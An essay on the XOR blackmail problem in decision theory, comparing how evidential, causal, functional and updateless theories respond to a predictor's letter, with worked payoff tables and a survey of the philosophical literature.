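| Total loss | $10,990,000 | $10,000,000 |
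| Average loss | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Both groups have ten infested houses. The payers are worse off by the $990,000 they send to the predictor. But an evidential agent who has received the letter compares only people who receive it, among whom payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each. This comparison leaves out the ten payers with termites, who never receive a letter. An agent that could commit before any letter arrived would commit to refusing, whether it followed EDT or CDT.

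The table also shows that the letter alone is no evidence of termites for an owner who doesn't know whether she is a payer. Ten of the predictor's 1,000 letters go to infested houses, so she would still give termites a probability of 1% after opening hers. She would learn that she is probably a payer, because 990 of the letters go to payers. Only the letter and her act together settle whether she has termites.

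More generally, if t is the probability of termites, a payer loses $1,000 × (1 − t) more on average than a refuser. The gap can be a much larger share of the total. The lecture notes *XOR Blackmail* (Melas Kyriazi, 2023) use a 10% chance of termites that cost 100 and a demand for 10. Payers then lose 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 on average, and refusers lose 10.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* has a slightly different sum. It forms part of the argument that functional decision theory, which scores the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure, also recommends refusing:

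```
pay:     −$1,001,000 × P(termites) − $1,000 × P(no termites)

refuse:  −$1,000,000 × P(termites)
```

The sum includes the $1,000 payment even when the payer has termites. But a payer with termites gets no letter, as the first row of the four worlds shows, so she loses $1,000,000 without paying the $1,000. With a 1% chance of termites, the average cost of paying is therefore $10,990, not $11,000. Not paying is still cheaper on average after this correction, unless termites are certain, in which case the two dispositions cost the same.

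The predictor can profit from this scheme without lying. It can inspect the houses in a town and write to the evidential agents whose houses have no termites. It earns nothing by writing to agents who refuse to pay. It can honestly send them the letter only if they do have termites, and Yudkowsky notes that they then get a valuable warning for free.

### Evidential Blackmail

The problem first appeared as Evidential Blackmail in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), with higher stakes and a corporate scandal instead of termites. Soares and Fallenstein were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to align advanced AI with human interests, and they wanted a procedure that would identify the best available decision in any situation. Their agent is an AI system that has made a fortune on the stock market. It hears rumours about the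 chief executive of a company it has invested in, and estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million.

An AI researcher, known for her honesty, has the agent's source code and can predict perfectly how it will respond to a message. She also finds out whether there will be a scandal. She writes to the agent if there will be no scandal and the agent will pay her $100 million, or if there will be a scandal and the agent will refuse. Her message explains this arrangement and asks for the money.

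The evidential agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, but if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it pays. The average losses before any message arrives are as follows.

```
payers:    0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

refusers:                         0.004 × $150 million =   $0.6 million
```

The disposition to pay is 167 times as expensive as the disposition to refuse. With termites in 1% of houses, the disposition to pay was only about 10% more expensive. The gap is wider here because the demand is much larger relative to the average loss. The homeowner faces an average loss of $10,000 from termites and pays $1,000, but this agent pays $100 million over a risk with an average cost of $0.6 million. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that EDT does not always identify the best available action. The researcher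 knows how the agent reasons and can take $100 million from it if there is no scandal, which is the likely case.

### An imperfect predictor

Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor and call the fallible case "a trivial exercise". The algebra is short, but the answer depends on how common termites are.

Let the predictor know for certain whether the house has termites, and let it predict the owner's response correctly with probability q, whether she would pay or refuse and whether or not she has termites. Assume also that termites, which have probability t, are independent of the disposition to pay. A payer with a clean house receives the letter if the prediction is right, which has probability q. A payer with termites receives it only if the predictor wrongly expects her to refuse, which has probability 1 − q. For refusers the two are the other way round. Bayes' theorem then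 gives the probability of termites for someone who has the letter:

```
P(termites | pay, letter)    =  t(1 − q) / [ t(1 − q) + (1 − t)q ]

P(termites | refuse, letter) =  tq / [ tq + (1 − t)(1 − q) ]
```

Paying costs $1,000 and termites cost $1,000,000, so an evidential agent pays if the second probability exceeds the first by more than 0.001.

When t is one half, the formulas reduce to 1 − q and q, which differ by 2q − 1. An EDT agent therefore pays when 2q − 1 exceeds 0.001, which means the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The threshold for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is the same, with the same two sums of money.

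When termites are rare, the predictor must be slightly more accurate, because the evidence has to shift a probability that starts near zero. With t at 1%, the threshold is about 51.3%, and a predictor that is right 99% of the time is well above it. Of 10,000 refusers, 100 have termites, and 99 of those receive the letter. Another 99 letters go by mistake to refusers without termites. So a refuser who receives the letter has a 50% chance of termites, compared with about 0.01% for a payer who receives it. The evidential scores are −$500,000 for refusing and about −$1,102 for paying.

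Evidential Blackmail, the original version, needs a much more accurate predictor than the termite version. The agent must pay $100 million to avoid the news of a $150 million loss, so EDT pays only if refusing raises the probability of a scandal by more than 2/3 compared with paying. If the scandal had even odds, the researcher would need to be right more than five times in six. At the stated odds of 0.4%, she must be right about 99.8% of the time. If she were right 99% of the time, an agent that refused after getting the message would have only a 28% chance of a scandal. Its expected loss would be about $43 million, less than the $100 million payment, so EDT would refuse. In the termite version, EDT pays even if the predictor is barely better than chance, because the payment is small relative to the loss.

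The causal agent refuses however accurate the predictor is. A refuser's average loss is $1,000,000 × t, since she never pays. A payer has the same average loss from termites, and also loses $1,000 whenever the letter comes. With 1% of houses infested and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, payers lose $10,980 on average and refusers lose $10,000.

All of these figures assume that whether an owner has termites is independent of whether they would refuse. If careless owners were more likely both to have termites and to refuse, refusing would be evidence of termites even without a letter. The case would then contain a common cause, like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, as well as a common effect.

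### From a forum puzzle to a journal

Before Soares and Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong posted a similar puzzle, *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha*, which built on an "xor problem" by Gary Drescher. A friend called Alpha tosses a coin to decide whether to put £1,000,000 or nothing in an envelope for you. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, then appears with a £10 note and tells you that he has predicted you will refuse it if and only if the million is in the envelope.

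Refusing the £10 now indicates that the envelope is full, so an evidential agent refuses. But people who would refuse meet Omega only when the envelope is full, and people who would accept meet him only when it is empty. If Omega appears whenever he can truthfully make his statement, accepters get £500,005 on average and refusers get £500,000. Several people in the discussion took a long time to accept this. One commenter compared refusing to trying to win the lottery by taking a dietary supplement and selling it to past winners. More of the people who take the supplement would then be winners, but your own chances would not change.

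Evidential Blackmail replaces the prize with a loss and makes the agent pay for good news. It first appeared in a 2014 technical report, which Soares and Fallenstein extended from a paper for a 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence. Later authors cite the report as 2015. Two papers added the termites, one by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) and the other a workshop paper by Soares and Levinstein (2017), also titled *Cheating Death in Damascus*. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the workshop paper, presented XOR blackmail as a more precise test of where EDT fails than earlier problems.

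Soares and Levinstein gave two reasons for using XOR blackmail instead of the smoking lesion. The smoking lesion requires an agent that is unsure of its own desires, and XOR blackmail, they wrote, is immune to the tickle defence. Defenders of EDT have disputed how much the case proves, but it does avoid the first problem. The homeowner can know exactly what she wants and still take her refusal to pay as evidence of termites, as long as she has not ruled out refusing.

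The revised paper came out in *The Journal of Philosophy* in May 2020, with Levinstein as first author. The workshop version's causal graph had shown only the infestation influencing the predictor. The revision added the agent's predisposition as a second influence, because the predictor cannot decide whether to send the letter without it. The workshop paper had described both EDT and CDT as facing "fatal counterexamples", but the published abstract omits "fatal". Levinstein returned to the case in 2024 with Yoaav Isaacs. They still count it as evidence that EDT is ostrich-like, but they regard the case's dependence on an exotic predictor as a weakness.

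## The case for and against paying

Critics of EDT use XOR blackmail to argue that the theory recommends an irrational act. Their argument has three premises:

1. Paying does nothing about the termites.
2. A rational agent does not give up $1,000 for an act that changes nothing else it cares about.
3. EDT tells a homeowner who has received the letter to pay.

Soares and Fallenstein reason this way about their original version and call the $100 million payment a needless loss. A defender of EDT could deny any of the three premises.

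### Does paying change anything?

In the comments on *Found Paper*, a LessWrong post by the gears to ascension (2023), jacob_cannell argued that the homeowner does influence the termites. He saw XOR blackmail as a variant of Newcomb's problem and argued that perfect prediction is roughly equivalent to time travel, because a decision that the predictor foresaw has already affected the agent's past. Another commenter, Heighn, agreed that a decision can influence a perfect prediction, but replied that the homeowner influences only the prediction, not the infestation.

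Heighn is right about this. The forecast determines only whether the letter is sent. If the owner had responded differently and the forecast had changed to match, that would have changed whether the letter was sent, but not whether the house had termites. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box according to its forecast, so the money changes with the forecast. XOR blackmail would have the same structure if the predictor put termites in the houses of people it expected to refuse. A smaller share of payers than refusers would then have infested houses, whereas in the actual problem the shares are equal.

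The premise about rational agents depends on what "changes" means. If it means "causes", the premise also rules out taking one box in Newcomb's problem, since leaving the $1,000 behind causes nothing good. A causal theorist accepts that, but an evidentialist can fairly object that the critic has assumed CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares can't use this sense either, because they endorse taking one box. They need a broader sense, in which an act also changes whatever depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure. In that sense, the act changes the prediction in both problems, but it doesn't change whether there are termites.

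So critics who disagree about Newcomb's problem agree that paying the blackmailer is pointless. Isaacs and Levinstein think this kind of agreement matters because a case counts more strongly against EDT if other standard theories don't share EDT's verdict.

An evidentialist can reject the broader sense as well and say that a payment is worthwhile if the agent should expect to be better off having made it. By that standard, the homeowner should pay. Evidentialists and their critics agree on her evidential scores but disagree about whether such scores are the right guide to action.

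### Knowing one's own motives

Other defenders of EDT deny that it recommends paying. In the smoking case, the tickle defence held that an agent who knows its own motives gets no further evidence from its act. Suppose the homeowner examines her beliefs and desires and concludes that she is 90% likely to pay. Her probability of termites, given the letter, is then 10%. But that probability is still zero given that she pays and one given that she refuses, because an infallible predictor's letter links the termites to what she does, whatever her motives. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she would pay even with perfect self-knowledge.

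That is correct for an infallible predictor, as long as her self-knowledge leaves both acts possible. It may not be correct for a fallible one. Suppose the predictor uses only her beliefs and desires, and is wrong only when she slips in a way nobody could foresee. If she knows her beliefs and desires and how the predictor uses them, she can work out the forecast herself. If the predictor forecast that she would pay, the letter means she has no termites, whatever she does next. If it forecast that she would refuse, she has termites and paying won't help. EDT recommends refusing in both cases.

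The tickle defence therefore fails when the predictor knows something about her future act that she can't learn by reflection. Huttegger accepted that his reconciliation of the two theories in Newcomb's problem has the same limit.

### Is paying ratifiable?

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that ratification doesn't help, because an evidential agent pays even if she knows that she is going to pay. To test whether an act is ratifiable, we have to imagine her deciding on it but then doing the other act. Whether the claim is right depends on whether the predictor would have foreseen that other act or only her decision.

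| Predictor foresees | She has decided to | Score if she pays | Score if she refuses | Is the decision ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her act | Pay | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Yes |
| Her act | Refuse | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | No |
| Her decision | Pay | −$1,000 | $0 | No |
| Her decision | Refuse | −$1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 | Yes |

If the predictor foresees her act, a slip between decision and act is evidence about the termites, and only paying is ratifiable. Van Fraassen's example of the two prisoners raised the same difficulty for Jeffrey. If the predictor foresees only her decision, such a slip is no evidence about the termites, and only refusing is ratifiable. In the usual statement of the problem, the predictor forecasts what she will do on receiving the letter, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares.

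However, their claim fails on Skyrms's definition of ratifiability, which compares causal scores. Her probability of termites would be zero for both acts if she learned that she would pay, and one for both if she learned that she would refuse. In either case, refusing would score $1,000 more, so it is the only ratifiable act, whatever the predictor foresees. But this definition relies on causal scores, so the result does little to vindicate EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein also distrust ratifiability requirements in general, because in some problems such requirements forbid every act.

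### Perhaps the reader is a simulation

Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, suggests that EDT's advice might also change if the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent. An agent reading the letter then can't tell whether she is the real homeowner or the simulation. Treutlein observes that agents with this uncertainty reason from a more impartial position.

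Whether this leads an evidential agent to refuse depends on how she assigns probabilities. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites, and that the predictor runs one simulation of each owner reading the letter, whether or not the house has termites. Suppose also that a simulated owner cares only about the real owner's money. She could use at least two rules to assign the probabilities.

- **Rule out only the worlds where nobody reads a letter.** There are no such worlds, because of the simulations. The probability of termites stays at 1% whether she pays or refuses. Paying scores −$10,990 and refusing −$10,000, so she refuses.
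- **Give a world more weight the more often someone reads the letter in it.** If she pays, there are two readings in the world without termites and one in the world with them, so the probability of termites falls to about 0.5%. If she refuses, it rises to about 2%. Paying scores about −$6,000 and refusing about −$19,800, so she pays.

Philosophers disagree about rules of this kind. The suggestion also doesn't apply to a predictor that doesn't run simulations, such as one that studies the owner's past behaviour.

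### "Why ain'cha rich?"

If EDT does recommend paying, its defenders can point to the results. One-boxers traditionally taunt two-boxers with the question "Why ain'cha rich?", which Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012), call the best-known argument for EDT. People who take one box get more on average than people who take both, so CDT recommends an option that everyone can foresee will do worse.

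The same argument seems to support paying the blackmailer, but whether people disposed to pay do better than those disposed to refuse depends on whom we compare. With termites in 1% of houses and an infallible predictor, the average losses are as follows.

| Group | Payers lose | Refusers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who receives the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Everyone the predictor considers | $10,990 | $10,000 |
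| Owners with termites | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Owners without termites | $1,000 | $0 |

Owners who pay do better than owners who refuse only among those who receive the letter. According to jacob_cannell, this is the relevant group because the problem stipulates that the letter has arrived. He agreed that an owner should commit to refusing if she could do so before any letter came.

### Which group is the right one?

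Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, treats the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument as an inference to the best explanation. If one group ends up richer, its members may have chosen better, or they may have had better opportunities. In his example, an observer puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box for people with blue eyes, and blue-eyed people happen to take only that box. They end up richer than everyone else, even though they always leave behind $1,000 they could also have taken. Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point with a dinner at which causal theorists may order from a five-star menu and evidential theorists must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but that doesn't show they are better at choosing.

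By this standard, it is unfair to compare payers with refusers only among those who get the letter, because all of those payers have sound houses and all of those refusers have termites, and neither group caused this. Comparing them among everyone the predictor considers is fair, because 1% of the houses in each group have termites.

A fallible predictor makes the unfairness easier to see, because some payers with termites and some refusers with sound houses then get the letter too. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one of 10,000 payers has termites and gets the letter by mistake. She loses $1,001,000, $1,000 more than a refuser with termites. Of 10,000 refusers, 99 have sound houses and get the letter by mistake. They lose nothing, while payers with sound houses who get the letter lose $1,000 each. Among all recipients, payers do better on average only because so few of them have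 termites.

An evidentialist can reply that if we sort the players of Newcomb's problem in the same way, by whether the opaque box is full, two-boxers do $1,000 better in each group. One-boxers don't accept that this settles Newcomb's problem, so they needn't accept the same argument here. Ahmed also disputes the idea that two-boxers are poor because they lacked the opportunity to be rich. He compares them with people in Frankfurt cases, where someone acts of his own accord but a hidden mechanism would have stopped him from doing anything else. Ahmed argues that anyone who says such a person had no opportunity to act differently can't use lack of opportunity to explain the two-boxers' poverty.

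But the comparison among everyone the predictor considers doesn't sort people by anything they don't know. A one-boxer can therefore accept this comparison in both problems, and it favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem and refusing to pay in XOR blackmail. The two problems differ because everyone in Newcomb's problem gets to play, whereas the blackmailer selects who receives a letter.

Selecting who gets to play can produce the same conflict in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an infallible predictor offers the boxes to every two-boxer but to only one in 10,000 one-boxers. One-boxers then get $100 on average and two-boxers get $1,000. An evidential agent who is offered the boxes will still take one, because one-boxers who get to play leave with $1,000,000. If "Why ain'cha rich?" is an argument about which kind of agent does well, it counts against EDT here.

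The evidentialist's best answer is that an agent with the letter is choosing whether to pay, not which kind of agent to be, and she knows that she has received the letter. To judge her act by the average for all owners, she would have to ignore that knowledge, and agents don't normally choose better by ignoring evidence. This seems to me to be the real disagreement, because both sides accept the arithmetic.

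### A fair test for EDT?

Wells looked for a case where evidential agents do worse although everyone has the same opportunities. His example uses a light in much the same way as XOR blackmail uses the letter. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and a predictor has forecast which the agent will do. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast was "free", and off if it holds the bill and the forecast was "pay". For the other two combinations, a second coin toss sets the light. The agent can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

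With a perfect predictor, the average results given each act are:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | +$3,000 | +$2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

An evidential agent that looks will pay for the box whatever it sees, and lose $2,000 on average. If it foresees this, it pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, for an average net loss of $1,000. A causal agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gives both agents the same chance of a cheque.

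In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed defends EDT by arguing that Wells has not described a decision problem in which evidential agents do worse than causal ones. He says Wells's example could be any of four problems, and that evidential agents do at least as well in each. Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT but also think Wells's comparison of the two agents fails. They argue that the agents expect themselves to act differently, so the agents have different probabilities and don't face the same problem.

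An evidentialist could defend paying the blackmailer along similar lines, by dividing the story into two problems. If owners can commit before any letter arrives, evidential and causal agents both commit to refusing and do equally well. If owners choose only after the letter arrives, then among those who face this choice, evidential agents lose less than causal agents. Evidential agents therefore do no worse in either problem. However, among owners who had no chance to commit, payers still lose $990 more on average than refusers.

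### Exotic predictors and unreliable intuitions

Isaacs and Levinstein noted one weakness of the case, that the predictor is too exotic. The main difficulty is imagining an owner who has good reason to trust the whole arrangement. She would have to trust that the predictor inspected the house, forecast her response to a letter she might never see, and kept to its rule about when to write. The predictor's accuracy is a lesser difficulty, since a success rate slightly above one half can be enough.

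How much XOR blackmail matters depends on what a decision theory is for. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, distinguishes a theory of ideal rationality from a choice of what to program into an AI system. Someone making the practical choice could dismiss a problem that the system would never face, but that is no reason to dismiss it when assessing a theory of ideal rationality. Evidentialists also can't easily object that XOR blackmail relies on a predictor, because their best-known argument against CDT, Newcomb's problem, relies on one too.

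The blackmailer responds to whether the owner would pay, not to the theory that leads her to pay, and so does not single out evidential agents for punishment. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. XOR blackmail meets this condition. Yudkowsky and Soares admit, however, that they have no precise definition of fairness. For example, a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a particular agent looks unfair to that agent, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour.

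Another worry is that the case relies on the intuition that paying is foolish. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that intuitions about such cases differ, and that any sensible theory is optimal by its own standard. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves distrust intuitions that change with a problem's framing, and the word "blackmail" may encourage people to refuse. Armstrong's £10 puzzle has no blackmailer, and it confused several readers.

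The average losses depend less on how the case is framed. Suppose the predictor demanded $900,000, which an evidential agent would still pay. In a town where 1% of payers and 1% of refusers had termites, payers would lose $901,000 on average and refusers would lose $10,000.

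## Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Suppose an evidential homeowner compares these averages before she knows whether a letter will come, and chooses a *policy*, a plan that fixes in advance what to do on each possible observation. She can plan to pay if the letter arrives, or plan to refuse. Her house has a 1% chance of termites either way, so neither policy is evidence about them. With an infallible predictor and the original demand of $1,000, planning to pay averages −$10,990 and planning to refuse averages −$10,000. She prefers the second policy, and would give up to $990 for a contract that bound her to it. If the letter arrives and she has no contract, she stops counting the cases in which it doesn't come, and pays.

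A decision theory is *dynamically inconsistent* if it recommends a plan and later recommends departing from it, even though the agent's goals haven't changed and the agent has learned nothing the plan didn't allow for. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz states the requirement for consistency, which is that it should be rational to settle on a plan in advance exactly when it is rational to carry out each step on reaching it.

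In most planning problems, each observation is equally likely under every policy, so an agent that picks the best act for each observation also follows the best policy. In XOR blackmail, however, the letter reaches 99% of payers and 1% of refusers, so the act that looks best to someone who has received it may not be part of the best policy.

### Causal decision theory has the same trouble

CDT recommends refusing both before and after the letter, but it is inconsistent in other problems. One is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a lift if she will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

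A causal agent who has reached the city doesn't pay, because paying would only lose her $1,000. An evidential agent doesn't pay either, because she already knows that she is safe. If they can foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them in the desert. On average, agents who would not pay lose $990,000, and agents who would pay lose $10,990. While still in the desert, a causal or evidential agent would sign a binding contract to pay.

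The *transparent Newcomb problem* has the same structure. Both boxes are transparent. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing the million, will leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who sees the million gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so CDT and EDT both recommend taking both. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, agents who follow this recommendation average $11,000. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, calculate that an agent who had bound herself to leave the $1,000 would average $990,010. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many people would pay the driver in the desert story but take both boxes here, because refusing to pay the driver would betray someone who saved your life.

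In Counterfactual Blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein published alongside the original XOR case, paying does prevent a loss. A researcher who can perfectly predict an AI system has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the system at least $150 million each. Once she releases it, the system can stop it only by paying $100 million within a day. She is very risk-averse and releases the virus only if she is confident that the system will pay.

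Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so a causal agent pays. The researcher can count on this, but she would never threaten an agent that would refuse. CDT therefore recommends building agents that refuse, even though it recommends paying once the threat has arrived. Even if she released the virus against refusers by mistake half the time, they would lose $75 million on average, less than the $100 million that payers lose.

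| | Plan both theories choose before any prediction | What EDT later recommends | What CDT later recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | Take one box | Take both |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay the driver | Don't pay | Don't pay |
| Transparent Newcomb | Take one box | Take both | Take both |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

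Each theory departs from the plan in four of the five problems. They also differ in how late an agent can still usefully commit. A causal agent must commit before the prediction. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. A causal agent signs the contract before the prediction but not after it. An evidential agent never needs the contract, because it takes one box anyway.

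An evidential agent, on the other hand, must commit before making the observation. Even if the blackmailer had already posted the letter, the homeowner would sign a contract to refuse to pay, as long as she hadn't yet learned whether a letter was coming.

The two deadlines differ in Retro Blackmail, where the researcher copies the system's source code before the system can modify itself. A causal agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect what the copy does. If it is certain that the copy would pay, it expects the virus regardless, and a modification that made it refuse would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to avoid being modified. An evidential agent would accept the modification, because accepting is evidence that the researcher has forecast a refusal.

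### Conditioning on the next act or on the whole policy

An evidential agent that acts repeatedly can treat either its next act or its whole future policy as evidence. Everitt and colleagues define a version of EDT for each. Let h be everything the agent has done and observed so far. Let a be its next act, e the observation that follows, and π the acts its policy prescribes after that.

```
action-evidential:  V(h, a) = Σ_e P(e | h, a)    · [ u(e) + V(h, a, e) ]

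policy-evidential:  V(h, a) = Σ_e P(e | h, a, π) · [ u(e) + V(h, a, e) ]
```

The last term is the value of carrying on with the policy after observing e. In both versions, the agent may adopt a policy only if every act in it will still look best when the time comes. The two corresponding versions of CDT are identical, because a causal agent learns nothing about the present from the acts it will choose later.

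Their example is a sequential version of the toxoplasmosis problem, which is the smoking lesion with a parasite and a kitten. Half of all agents have a parasite that makes them want to pet cats and costs them 10 units of utility. A doctor can remove it for a fee of 4. Agents who skip the doctor may meet a kitten, and petting it is worth 1. Of 1,000 agents who skip the doctor:

| | Infected | Healthy |
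|---|---|---|
| Fall ill without meeting a kitten | 400 | 0 |
| Meet a kitten and pet it | 80 | 100 |
| Meet a kitten and leave it alone | 20 | 400 |

An evidential agent that meets the kitten leaves it alone. On average, the 420 agents who do so lose 0.48, since only 20 of them are infected, while those who pet it lose 3.44. The remaining choice is whether to see the doctor first.

The action-evidential agent conditions only on skipping the doctor. It expects a 40% chance of falling ill at once and a 60% chance of meeting the kitten, for an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.48, or about 4.29. The doctor's fee of 4 is smaller, so the agent pays it.

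The policy-evidential agent conditions on both skipping the doctor and leaving any kitten alone, so it counts only agents whose acts match that plan. All 420 who left a kitten alone match. The 400 who fell ill never met a kitten, but in this model they still make a second, pointless choice between the same two acts, and half of them match by chance. Of the 620 agents counted, 200 fell ill at once and 20 are infected but left the kitten alone. The average loss is 2,200/620, or about 3.55, so this agent skips the doctor.

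Everitt and colleagues explain the result by saying that an agent who would leave a kitten alone is probably healthy. But their figure depends on the pointless choice. Without it, all 400 agents who fell ill would match the plan, the average loss would rise to 4,200/820, or about 5.12, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too. Capturing their explanation requires knowing what the agents who never met a kitten *would* have done. If 80% of all infected agents and 20% of all healthy ones would have petted one, then 100 infected and 400 healthy agents would have left it alone. Their average loss would be 2, so skipping the doctor would clearly be better.

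The homeowner also pays if she conditions on her whole policy. When she decides, the letter is already part of h and she has no later acts to condition on, so the two formulas give the same answer.

### Updateless choice

To refuse to pay, an evidential homeowner has to evaluate her options without taking the letter into account. An *updateless* agent ranks policies using the probabilities it had before making its observation, then does what the best policy assigns to that observation. Its act can still depend on what it observes, because a policy can assign different acts to different observations. Wei Dai proposed a theory of this kind in 2009.

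MacDermott and colleagues point out that this requires two changes. The agent must choose a decision rule instead of an act, and she must stop conditioning on the observation. The first change alone doesn't alter her choice here because, given the letter, the rule "pay if the letter comes" still scores −$1,000 and the rule "refuse if the letter comes" still scores −$1,000,000. With both changes, paying scores −$10,990 and refusing scores −$10,000, as she calculated beforehand, so she refuses.

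Such an agent must be able to suppose "I would pay if I saw the letter" without supposing that she sees it. In *Conditioning on Conditionals*, Garrabrant (2017) shows that it isn't obvious how to do this, because the supposition is not an ordinary event with a probability of its own. For example, if there are two possible observations and two acts, and all four combinations are equally likely, there are at least two ways to adjust the probabilities when supposing that the agent would do the first act if she made the first observation.

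- **Delete the excluded combination.** The other three get a probability of 1/3 each. The first observation has become less likely, falling from 1/2 to 1/3, although the agent has only made a supposition about its own act.
- **Move the probability of the excluded combination to the permitted act.** The first observation then keeps its probability of 1/2.

Garrabrant prefers the second method, but notes that an agent using it will think it can never affect how likely an observation is. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the reason to leave the $1,000 is that being disposed to do so makes the agent more likely to see a full box.

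Neither method stops the homeowner from paying. In the earlier example of 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, ten houses in each group are infested. If she supposes by deletion that she would pay, she removes the ten refusers who get letters, and the average loss among the rest is about $5,500. If she supposes that she would refuse, she removes the 990 payers who get letters, and the average loss is about $19,800. With the second method, the average losses are $5,500 for paying and $505,000 for refusing. Paying looks better with both methods because each alters only the people who received letters. The ten payers with termites received none, so they still count when she supposes that she would refuse.

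Garrabrant suggests treating the predictor's model of the agent as a second copy of the agent, and supposing that both make the same choice. That would remove the remaining refusers when the homeowner supposes that she would pay, and the remaining payers when she supposes that she would refuse. He finds this unsatisfying because the agent has to know in advance where all its copies are. MacDermott and colleagues instead add a variable for the agent's decision rule to the causal graph, with arrows to both the act and the prediction. Conditioning on this variable selects all 1,000 payers or all 1,000 refusers, whether or not they received a letter.

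Updateless EDT removes only the correlation that the letter creates. If 1.1% of refusers and 1% of payers had termites for some reason unrelated to the letter, refusers would lose $11,000 on average and payers $10,990, so an updateless evidential agent would pay. The agent would also abstain from smoking in the smoking lesion problem if its decision rule were evidence of the lesion. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, which is also updateless, because the two seem to disagree only on problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

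### Does the earlier standpoint have authority?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend updateless choice by appeal to precommitment. Causal and evidential agents would bind themselves to leave the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem if they could. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, they argue, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one were bound, because the predictor responds to the act, not the contract. Contracts cost money and require foresight. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that an evidential agent must understand the whole problem and have a chance to commit before it sees the boxes. A homeowner who first hears of the scheme when she opens the letter has had no chance to commit.

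Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent choosing among policies can always imitate an agent that conditions on its observations, but the reverse isn't true. The best policy therefore does at least as well on average as choosing act by act.

Others deny that this shows anything about which act is rational. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if a decision rule leads to disaster only when agents can't bind themselves, that is no objection to the rule. Meacham rejects this claim in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). On his own theory, as Isaacs and Levinstein summarise it, an agent should do roughly what it would have wanted to bind itself to at the beginning of its life, before anyone had made predictions about it.

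The main objection to updateless choice is that an agent should act on all the evidence it has. Signing a contract in the desert gets the hitchhiker a lift, but once she is in the city, she gains nothing by paying. She can agree that it was good to be the kind of person who pays and still deny that this is a reason to pay now. A disposition may be profitable only because someone is rewarding it. Schwarz imagines a demon that rewards people for being disposed to take both boxes, and sees no relevant difference between this demon and Newcomb's predictor. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal decision theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time.

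An evidentialist can also say that the homeowner never changes her mind about the act. Even before any letter comes, she would rather learn that she pays than that she refuses, *supposing that the letter arrives*. Her ranking of policies differs because it also covers the case where no letter arrives. According to *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a LessWrong post, philosophers who think agents should stick to their plans draw a similar distinction between an earlier question about a whole gamble and a later one about only part of it. They use the distinction to defend keeping to the plan, but an evidentialist can equally use it to defend departing from the plan.

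Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes the stricter test that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He argues that EDT fails this test and CDT passes. Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection*, replies that if an agent's present beliefs properly reflect what it expects to believe later, its present desires will match its expected later desires. In XOR blackmail, a homeowner who plans to refuse doesn't clearly fail the test. She will wish she were a payer if a letter comes and be glad she isn't if none does, and she can't tell in advance which will happen.

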